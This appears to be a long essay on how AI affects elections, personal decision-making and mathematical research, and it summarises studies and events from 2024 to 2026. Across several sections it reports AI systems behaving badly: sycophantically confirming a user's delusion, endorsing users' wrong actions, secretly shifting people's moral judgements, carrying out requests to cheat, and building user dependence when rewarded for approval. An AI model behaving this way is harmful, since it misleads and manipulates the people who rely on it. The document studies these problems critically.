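*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more than that. AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. People also gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to AI than after a neutral chat, compared with 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

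AI probably won because it writes so fast. It sent almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while the debaters needed a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than coached debaters. People's sense that their conversation partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

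All of these effects faded, although the figures below are not strictly comparable because the experiments used different models and topics.

| Experiment | Average shift straight after the conversation | What remained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: British policy issues | 9.4 points | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin's team: Harris or Trump | 2–3 points | About a third after one month |
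| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: British policy issues | 12.9 points, among people who answered again later | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |

### Why the effect may be smaller in a campaign

The British researchers paid people to take part, and the Americans in Lin's experiment knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In a real campaign, voters have to agree to talk to a chatbot and can leave at any time. The people most willing to talk to a candidate's chatbot probably already support her.

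Suppose four million people vote in a state and a campaign persuades 2 per cent of them, or 80,000, to have a long conversation with its chatbot. If 3 per cent of those people switch from the opponent to the campaign's candidate, she gains 2,400 votes and her opponent loses 2,400. This shifts the margin by 4,800 votes, or about a tenth of a percentage point. A shift that small would rarely change the result, but it would have been more than enough to do so in Florida in 2000, when 537 votes decided the presidency.

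Both campaigns can use chatbots, and if they reach the same voters, their efforts may largely cancel out, as advertising often does. People may also discount a chatbot they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

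These limits are weaker for chatbots that people already use for other things. Hundreds of millions of people talk to a general-purpose chatbot every week, sometimes about politics, without a campaign having to persuade them to start. If a developer altered how its model discussed a candidate, the change could reach more voters than any canvassing operation. Competition between the campaigns would not prevent this, because both might depend on the same few developers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for.

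### Accounts that imitate public opinion

Persuasion can also work indirectly, by making an unusual view look common. In January 2026, researchers including Daniel Schroeder and Jonas Kunst warned in *Science* about "AI swarms". Older networks of fake accounts were often easy to spot because they posted identical text. In a swarm, one operator could run thousands of accounts with distinct histories and styles that reply to one another and learn which messages spread. A user who saw fifty accounts that seemed to belong to unconnected neighbours complain about the same candidate might reasonably take the complaints seriously.

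There is good evidence that AI accounts can pass as people. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum. Some accounts claimed invented identities, including a trauma counsellor. Users learned about the experiment only when the researchers told the moderators, and the researchers decided not to publish because of the outcry.

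Governments have also tried AI persuasion. In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian operation that used AI to help create fictitious people on the social network X, and had searched 968 accounts. Later that year, US intelligence officials warned that Russia and Iran were using AI in social media posts and fake news articles, Digiday reported.

The evidence that such accounts change elections is much weaker. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its models, but that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. OpenAI has reason to play down the misuse of its models, and a very successful swarm might escape notice, but nobody has shown that one has decided an election.

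Fake opinion can flood the channels between citizens and officials, even without modern AI. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with simple software. Officials could spot many of the fakes because they repeated the same phrases, but language models can word every letter differently. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 letters to American state legislators, who answered those written by AI almost as often as those written by students.

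### The alarms about microtargeting and deepfakes

In 2018, the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, violating their privacy. The firm had boasted that it could match political messages to each voter's personality, and many people feared that this had helped Trump win in 2016. But Britain's data protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used common methods.

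AI should make microtargeting easier, because it can write a different message for every voter. So far the benefit looks small. In the large British experiment, giving the models personal information made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Researchers still disagree, and Salvi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that most scholars accept that microtargeting works. But its critics' worst fear, that a campaign could control voters by knowing their personalities, has not come true.

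The alarm about deepfakes in 2024 was partly premature. That January, voters in New Hampshire received calls in an artificial version of President Biden's voice that urged them not to vote in the primary. Experts expected many more such tricks, but they did not appear in large numbers, according to Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*. Old videos and false posts were enough for people who wanted to mislead voters. Huo (2024), in *How AI has been used this campaign cycle*, reported that AI mostly produced memes and visual commentary.

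New laws and company rules may have helped in 2024, but campaigns also held back because they feared a backlash. PolitiFact reported signs that this reluctance was fading, partly because the Trump administration regularly publishes AI images. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the technology was already available, but the belief that using it was unacceptable had disappeared. Campaign deepfakes therefore did become common, about two years later than predicted. Many of the 2026 deepfakes came openly from American campaigns and committees rather than from anonymous foreigners. The prediction that they would change election results remains unproven.

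### Laws on labels and deepfakes

The United States has no general federal rule on AI in political ads, although Congress considered banning fake photographs as early as 1912, after a conman produced one of himself with President Taft (WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025)). More than 30 states had passed laws by June 2026, most commonly requiring labels on deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). New York also bans some election deepfakes shortly before a vote. Bans are legally risky because the US Constitution strongly protects political speech, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a Californian law against deceptive election deepfakes for this reason. Labels are easier to defend in court but also easier to evade. UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US* reported that one Paxton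 video showed its label for only three seconds. Even a clear label may do little, since research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. The European Union's rules on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, focus instead on who paid for an ad and whose personal data it used. Those rules would help voters identify the sponsor of a deepfake ad, but not the owner of fake accounts that spread deepfakes without buying ads.

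### One bad election or a lasting loss of self-government

Elections depend most on voters who make up their own minds, and AI has not taken over that role. In 2026 it mainly replaced film crews and actors, and some campaigns used it to exchange text messages with voters. A voter who always voted as a chatbot told her would hand over much more than those campaigns did, because the chatbot would be making her decision even though she marked the ballot herself.

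Because the deepfake ads of 2026 were public, journalists identified them and Talarico could tell voters that they misrepresented him. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so if one falsely tells a woman that a candidate voted to close her local hospital, the candidate never hears the claim and cannot deny it. The experiments suggest that she is unlikely to notice that the claim is false. Outsiders could test the chatbot by asking it the same questions, but they would not know exactly what it had told her.

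A single bad election result can usually be reversed. Voters can remove a president after four years and a member of the House of Representatives after two, and courts can sometimes act sooner. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence agencies reported that coordinated TikTok accounts had promoted the leading candidate, and the country voted again in May 2025. There was little public evidence that AI had played an important part, and cancelling an election on the word of intelligence agencies is itself dangerous.

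This remedy works only if voters can still learn from evidence. In August 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd waiting for Harris was made with AI. If people come to dismiss every embarrassing recording this way, a minister filmed taking a bribe can deny it and keep her seat, and the next election will not correct the last one. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, fears that voters will decide "I'm not going to believe anything". A survey found that 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, but people who worry about fakes may still believe true reports, and the worry may even make them check more carefully.

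So far, there is no good evidence of such a lasting change. Rebuilding trust would be harder than rerunning an election, because courts cannot order people to trust newspapers. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI ads to be indistinguishable from real ones by 2028. If he is right, voters will have to judge a video by who published it and whether other sources confirm it, as they already must with printed quotations, because a false quotation looks the same as a true one.

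## Personal judgement and values: what people hand over to a chatbot

People can hand a chatbot other decisions besides how to vote. Users also ask whether to leave a husband, how to answer a mother's angry message, or whether they were wrong to lose their temper. No institution employs anyone to make these decisions, but most institutions rely on people making them for themselves. A contract, for example, binds two people partly because each chose to sign it. If people stopped judging for themselves, contracts and elections would reflect their chatbots' recommendations instead of their own choices.

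The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Sharma, McCain and colleagues. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

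Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not her own, or her actions do not match her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might tell her that the land is poor scrub when endangered species live there. It might get the facts right but push her into ranking jobs above wildlife, although she cares more about wildlife. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but ask the chatbot to write her public comment because she is busy, and send a text that does not express her view.

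This kind of disempowerment is narrower than the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues feared. Even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense if he understands his situation and acts on his own values.

The researchers measured a conversation's potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions, because they could not see what users truly valued or what they did after closing the chat. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the problem hardly arises, such as requests for help with code. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. The rating was mild if the chatbot failed to correct a wrong statistic, and severe if it confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. It was also mild if a user asked "should I send this now?", and severe if they handed over many decisions in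 different parts of life.

### How often it happened

The rates below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it. The last column assumes 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers considered a cautious figure for a large chatbot.

| What the conversation might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per day at 100 million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
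| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 60 | About 1 in 245 | About 1 in 1,300 | About 76,000 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 70 | About 1 in 210 | About 1 in 2,100 | About 48,000 |
| Actions | About 1 in 50 | About 1 in 110 | About 1 in 6,000 | About 17,000 |

These figures are for conversations, not people, and one conversation can appear in more than one row. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one scale, compared with roughly 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture, and below 1 per cent of those on software development. Software came up in about 40 per cent of all conversations, so a chatbot that people use mainly to talk about their lives might have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

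In conversations that risked distorting beliefs, Claude rarely made things up and more often agreed too readily with what the user already thought. For example, it answered "CONFIRMED" to someone who believed intelligence agencies were stalking her. In conversations about actions, it often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives.

Some users returned to the same conversation and revealed what had happened. The researchers found signs that people had adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and had taken actions inconsistent with their values in 0.018 per cent. Some who had sent messages Claude had written immediately regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". These rates probably leave out many cases, because most people with regrets have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

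Users usually asked for what they got, with messages such as "am I wrong?" or "tell me what to say", and seldom argued with the answer. They gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed above average where they had acted on false beliefs. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that a conversation did no harm.

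In more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics does not fully explain the trend. But users who leave ratings are not typical, and the kinds of users who do so may have changed. As models improved, fewer people may have bothered to report simple failures, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

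The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. Claude rated its own conversations, and the researchers reported over 95 per cent agreement with human ratings, but they counted any rating within one level of the human's as agreement. A moderate case that Claude rated severe would therefore count as agreement, and because severe cases are so rare, a few such mistakes can change the rate considerably. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which could make the rates too low. The researchers studied each conversation separately, so they could not distinguish one bad evening from long-term dependence.

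Outside researchers have since found that people usually direct the chatbot's work. Anthropic (2026) let three research groups design their own studies of conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. In over half of the conversations that the Stanford University group studied, people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote rather than copying it.

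### Chatbots that take the user's side

Researchers call too much agreement from a chatbot sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that they were. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these cases.

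They then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real quarrel of their own with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds of messages, people who had talked to the approving model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who only imagined the quarrel. Participants also trusted the approving model more and were about 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

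In one of the experiments, some participants thought that a person had written the flattering reply, and it affected their judgement just as much. Flattery from a friend may therefore do the same damage, but friends, unlike chatbots, often disagree with us and are not available at all hours.

The experiments had no neutral model, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. The researchers measured people's intentions after a single conversation and did not measure whether their friendships suffered. Anthropic reports that its newer models flatter users less, but developers still have a commercial reason to keep some flattery, because users like it and come back.

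A chatbot can also be instructed to change a user's mind. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly. Participants discussed some of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and had neutral conversations about the others. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts that a participant had judged harshly, and the average rating of these acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale. It argued for strictness on acts judged mildly, and their average rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Neither shift had faded two weeks later.

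This would be worrying if it held up, since the effects of political chatbots shrink within months. But people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time without any persuasion, and the chatbot always pushed towards milder ratings. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because their ratings started near the middle of the scale. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled the problem out. A larger experiment in which the chatbot tried to make some harsh ratings even harsher would be more convincing.

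### Cheating through a machine

People may also use AI to do what they would be ashamed to do themselves. For *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so participants could earn more by lying. Some reported ten rolls themselves, while others told a simple program how to report for them.

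| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote an exact rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

To cheat with a rule, a participant had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6". With the dial, she could ask for profit and leave the method to the program. The dial measure is a little strict, because it counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch from full accuracy as a cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported.

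When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. In a similar game about tax, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income on average and a human agent to declare 85.0 per cent. So people were not much more dishonest when they delegated to AI than when they delegated to a person.

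Across the two games, language models carried out about 60 to 95 per cent of the requests for full cheating, while human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent, although refusing cost them money. An explicit ban on cheating in the instructions made the models much more honest, but general reminders about integrity mostly did not. The models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

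People delegated selfish choices to other people before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment in which people who had to share money through a human agent tended to pick the agent who would give away the least. AI makes such delegation easier and removes the employee who might have refused. Yet 74 per cent of Köbis and colleagues' participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

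### When is a change in values a loss?

If chatbots do change what people think is right, the new values may still be better than the old ones. Philosophers often discuss this problem using the example of the contraceptive pill. According to *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), the pill gave women far more control over pregnancy, education and careers, and so changed norms about sex before marriage, family planning and women's work. It made pregnancy much less likely, which removed one of the main reasons for the rule against sex before marriage. The women's movement and the law also contributed to these changes, though the US Supreme Court did not guarantee unmarried people access to contraception until 1972.

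*Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) lists six ways technology can change morals. It can add options, make a decision easier or harder, make new relationships possible, alter what people expect from each other, shift the balance of power between them, or change how they see a situation. The contraceptive pill did several of these things, and chatbots may too. They make it much easier to get a moral verdict, which used to mean confessing to someone whose opinion mattered. They may also change what people expect from each other. If a man suspects that his wife's apology came from a chatbot, he may no longer take it as a sign that she has thought about what she did.

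Judging new values by the old ones doesn't settle whether such a change is a loss, because people already disagreed about the old values. By that test, the contraceptive pill was a loss to the Catholic Church, which condemned it in 1968, and a gain to people who had thought the old rules unjust.

Another test is whether people accept their new values when they think them over. This is close to Sharma and colleagues' idea of values that are one's own, and its advantage is that nobody else has to decide which values are good. But people who have been successfully manipulated also accept the result. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement expressed no regret.

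A more useful test of a change in values is whether people could see what was influencing them, hear the other side and change back. The pill does fairly well on this test, because bishops, doctors, feminists and legislators argued about it in public for years, and a woman who decided against it could stop taking it. Not every change in values gets such a debate. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) notes that some settle quietly into new routines, and this is more likely when the influence works through millions of private conversations. By this test, the participants in Hong Kong lost something even if the chatbot moved them to a wiser view, because they did not know it was meant to influence them.

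### Krook's argument about autonomy

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people could permanently lose their autonomy even if AI always acted in their interests. He defines autonomy as the capacity to direct one's own life from one's own motives, without outside control. As AI becomes better than people at more tasks, he expects a tipping point after which it no longer makes sense for people to decide for themselves, because their results would be worse. He predicts that they will hand over decisions about work, love and politics, and then lose the skills they no longer practise, including critical thinking and caring for others. He also expects institutions to come to prefer the machines' decisions and resist human ones.

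Krook compares this future to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for an adult who cannot manage her own affairs. AI would become everyone's guardian. Life might be comfortable, but Krook thinks no reward can make up for lost autonomy. He points out that American slave owners defended slavery by claiming that slaves were happy, and that hardly anyone today would accept that defence.

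The comparison with slavery shows that contentment is poor evidence of freedom, which is a smaller claim than the one he makes. The smaller claim fits the high ratings that users gave to some of the worst conversations with Claude. But slaves could not leave, and people often give up some autonomy for good reasons. Patients let surgeons make decisions for them while they are unconscious, and monks take a vow of obedience.

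Krook also moves too quickly from the claim that AI is better at reaching a goal to the claim that AI should choose the goal. A chatbot may be able to tell a woman which of two jobs pays more, and perhaps which one she would enjoy, but it cannot settle how much money should matter to her without replacing her values with its own. There is also no good evidence yet that people live better by following a chatbot's advice. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found lasting benefits for well-being.

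His most important claim is that the decline would be irreversible. A simple model in Oberman (2026), *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, helps to show what that would require. Let *r* be the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser. After each round of advice, it becomes

*r*(new) = (1 − *d*) × *r* + *g* × (1 − *r*)

where *g* measures how strongly the adviser's messages build reliance and *d* how quickly reliance fades. Suppose *g* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.05. A person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 20 per cent of the time after one round, 35 per cent after two and about 75 per cent after ten, and the share levels off at 80 per cent. If the messages then stop building reliance, it falls to about 39 per cent in 14 rounds and keeps falling.

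So in this model, reliance alone never becomes irreversible, as long as it fades at all. Oberman acknowledges that he leaves out the loss of skill. His example is a driver who follows directions for a year and can no longer find the route alone. She is still free to ignore the directions, but that freedom is worth less to her than it was. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, as many of Claude's users seem to do.

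Oberman's model also shows that the length of the relationship can affect whether an adviser benefits from making the user reliant on it. In one worked example, an adviser rewarded for the user's approval gains nothing from building reliance if its memory is wiped every 15 rounds, but gains if the session lasts 16. Developers who give chatbots long memories and train them on user approval may therefore be encouraging dependence without intending to.

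### Doctors, priests and friends

An obvious objection is that people have always relied on others to tell them what to believe and do. Sharma and colleagues largely accept this and do not count deference as a harm in itself. They point out that a doctor could disempower a patient in much the same way, since she controls the prescription and much of what the patient understands about his illness. The medical profession has responded with ethical training and rules about consent, and doctors can lose their licences, but a chatbot that gives medical advice has no licence.

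People have relied on a single authority for moral verdicts before. From 1215 the Catholic Church required adults to confess to a priest at least once a year, so much of Europe took guidance on right and wrong from one institution. That reliance weakened, partly because Protestant churches and printed books offered other views. This is encouraging for anyone worried about Krook's tipping point, although the change took centuries.

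Most people today have several advisers, who know different things and often disagree. A woman may ask a doctor about her health, an accountant about her taxes and a sister about her boyfriend. The most dependent users in the Claude study took all such questions to one chatbot, and also asked it whether to shower or eat first. Like the faulty rule in Robodebt, a bias in a popular model's advice could affect everyone who relied on it.

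Some people have no friend or relative to ask. In about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence, the user's support from other people had collapsed. For these users, as for the tenant without a lawyer in Perlman's example, the alternative to a chatbot may be no advice at all, and taking the chatbot away would not restore their independence.

The risk of permanent loss is probably greatest for the young. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they talked to AI instead of people for "serious conversations". An adult who stops using a chatbot can go back to habits she formed before she had one, but a teenager who has never made up after a quarrel without a chatbot's script would have to learn how as an adult. Researchers would need to follow such teenagers for years to find out how many of them eventually learn.

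## Mathematics: a profession whose central task machines can now do

Mathematicians learn their subject largely by struggling with problems. Until recently they also had to struggle because only people could prove hard theorems. AI now proves many of them, including some that several generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. Mathematics has handed over more of its central task than any other institution in these case studies.

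### Autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore solved or made progress on nearly one in ten.

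The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because they all depended on an argument with a sign error. It also revised fourteen others, as Retraction Watch found and Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a computer-checked proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Somebody writes such a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The program cannot determine whether the theorem is interesting, or whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask.

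This limit mattered in December, when Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that a transformation of a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates always leaves some line in place. For decades nobody knew whether something similar was true in Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions.

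On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that resolves the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing a transformation with no invariant subspaces except the trivial ones. The paper lists "Claude (Anthropic)" as its author. Claude started from an OpenAI manuscript on a weaker problem, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed its argument, according to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026). Lean, the proof-checking software, checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it is given, and that statement could describe an easier problem. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself describes rebuilding the proof, running it through three separate checkers and confirming that the formal statement matched the invariant subspace problem.

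Other AI results appear under human names. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points of a network. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that month.

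### What Thurston did to his own field

A few people typing questions into a model might soon be enough to sort true mathematical statements from false ones. But mathematicians also choose which problems deserve attention, train students, check one another's arguments, give credit for ideas, and explain results until other people can use them. Proving theorems used to serve several of these purposes at once. A doctoral student who proved something new learned the craft, gave her colleagues an idea to build on, and earned a chance at a job.

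In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the American mathematician William Thurston described how work can serve one of these purposes but not another. In the early 1970s he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He proved theorem after theorem, and within a few years mathematicians were advising students to avoid the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions remained. People had left partly because his papers gave proofs without the background readers needed to think as he did.

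In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, Thurston spent much more time explaining his methods and left theorems for others to prove, and the field grew. He concluded that mathematicians had wanted understanding from him more than answers, and that much of their knowledge exists in communities of people who think about the same subject, not only in print.

AI companies could now do to most of mathematics what Thurston did to foliations. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a letter from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in the subject, makes a similar argument. The medallists wrote that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until it could go into a textbook. This worked because people could rarely solve a hard problem without understanding something new. A model can produce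 a correct proof that leaves everyone as puzzled as before. According to La Nación's *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos*, Terence Tao, one of the signatories, wrote that the goal is then reached without the lessons.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, mathematicians first faced a proof that nobody could read in full. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which a computer took more than 1,000 hours to check.

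Some mathematicians refused to call this a proof. Others worried about programming errors, although the most serious mistake was in the part that people had checked by hand. A student found it a few years later, and Appel and Haken repaired it. Thurston thought people were unhappy because the computer had confirmed that four colours suffice without helping them see why, and that doubts about the theorem had little to do with it.

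Mathematicians adapted to the 1976 computer proof of the four-colour theorem. Four of them published a simpler proof in 1997, with 633 cases, which still needed a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a program checked all the reasoning. But this precedent is only partly reassuring, because Appel and Haken devised the strategy themselves, could explain it to colleagues, and used the computer only for the tedious work. In 2026 the strategy often comes from the model. There was also only one such theorem in 1976, so other mathematicians could go on working as before.

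### Reading a proof that no person wrote

People can sometimes recover the ideas afterwards. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about systems of equations that cannot all be true together. Most experts assume that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. If they are right, the conjecture implies that no efficient method can reliably find values that satisfy just 1 per cent of the equations, even when some choice of values would satisfy 99 per cent. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009.

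*Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) and earlier posts on her husband's blog describe how she studied the paper. On the first night she texted him that it read as if someone on psychedelics had written it, with confusing citations and key claims scattered through the text. She spent the next few weeks on almost nothing else, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and several colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of October she had given two talks on the proof, in which she identified its main new idea and some smaller tricks that might be useful elsewhere.

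This is good evidence that people can come to understand an AI proof that is opaque at first. But some of the world's leading experts needed weeks to understand the most celebrated result in the collection, and few of the others will get so much attention. Infobae reported that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant.

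No one could realistically read the longest computer-checked proofs. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean code runs to about 17.4 million lines, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. Aaronson has accepted as correct a proof about a conjecture named after him, although he does not fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

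Mathematicians already relied on results they had not checked. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, pointed out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the classification of finite simple groups, roughly a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He thought it might take a community of mathematicians to interpret an AI proof, as it does for some human ones. But in 2025 somebody alive had usually thought through each part of a long proof, and nobody has yet done that for some of the new AI proofs.

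### Two papers a month

The growing number of papers has strained arXiv, the website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post work before journals review it. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Since 1 October, arXiv has accepted no more than two papers a month from each submitter. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap.

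Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education. But October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose only about 1 per cent, which is slow for a site whose traffic had been doubling every two years. The limit may have had some effect, but one month is too little to tell. The limit also cannot restrain people who write their first paper with AI, or a company that posts its manuscripts elsewhere, as OpenAI did with 722 of them.

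Reviewers face the same problem. Aaronson expects that AI will have to do part of the reviewing, because editors have no other way to cope with the number of papers. If so, AI reviews will help determine which AI-written papers people get to read.

### Who gets the credit?

In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Anthropic named Claude as an author without needing a journal's approval, because it published the paper in its own online repository. The spanning tree paper has three human authors, who say the main ideas were not theirs. AI supplied the central ideas in both cases, so the names at the top of a paper no longer show who thought of the proof.

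Aaronson asked whether a person who puts her name on a theorem must now have helped find the proof, or whether it is enough to understand it, answer questions about it and vouch for it. Many papers in his field now carry a statement on how the authors used AI, and he says this is often the first thing he wants to know. In the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, drafted after a workshop in the Netherlands, mathematicians ask their colleagues to disclose such use carefully and to affirm the "humanity of authorship" (IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration (The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*).

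OpenAI has said that it takes responsibility for the correctness of its results (Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026)). That is useful, but Lean can settle most questions of correctness. The most bitter dispute has been about credit. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related equations with Alpöge. He accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after hearing about their research and of copying their approach, which OpenAI denied (The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026)). Both efforts built on ideas from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

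Mathematicians need credit for their results because universities use it to decide whom to employ. A young mathematician who spends three years on a problem can now lose the credit to a company whose AI solves it in a weekend. Human rivals could always have solved it first, but they were few, and they couldn't work on 4,000 problems at once.

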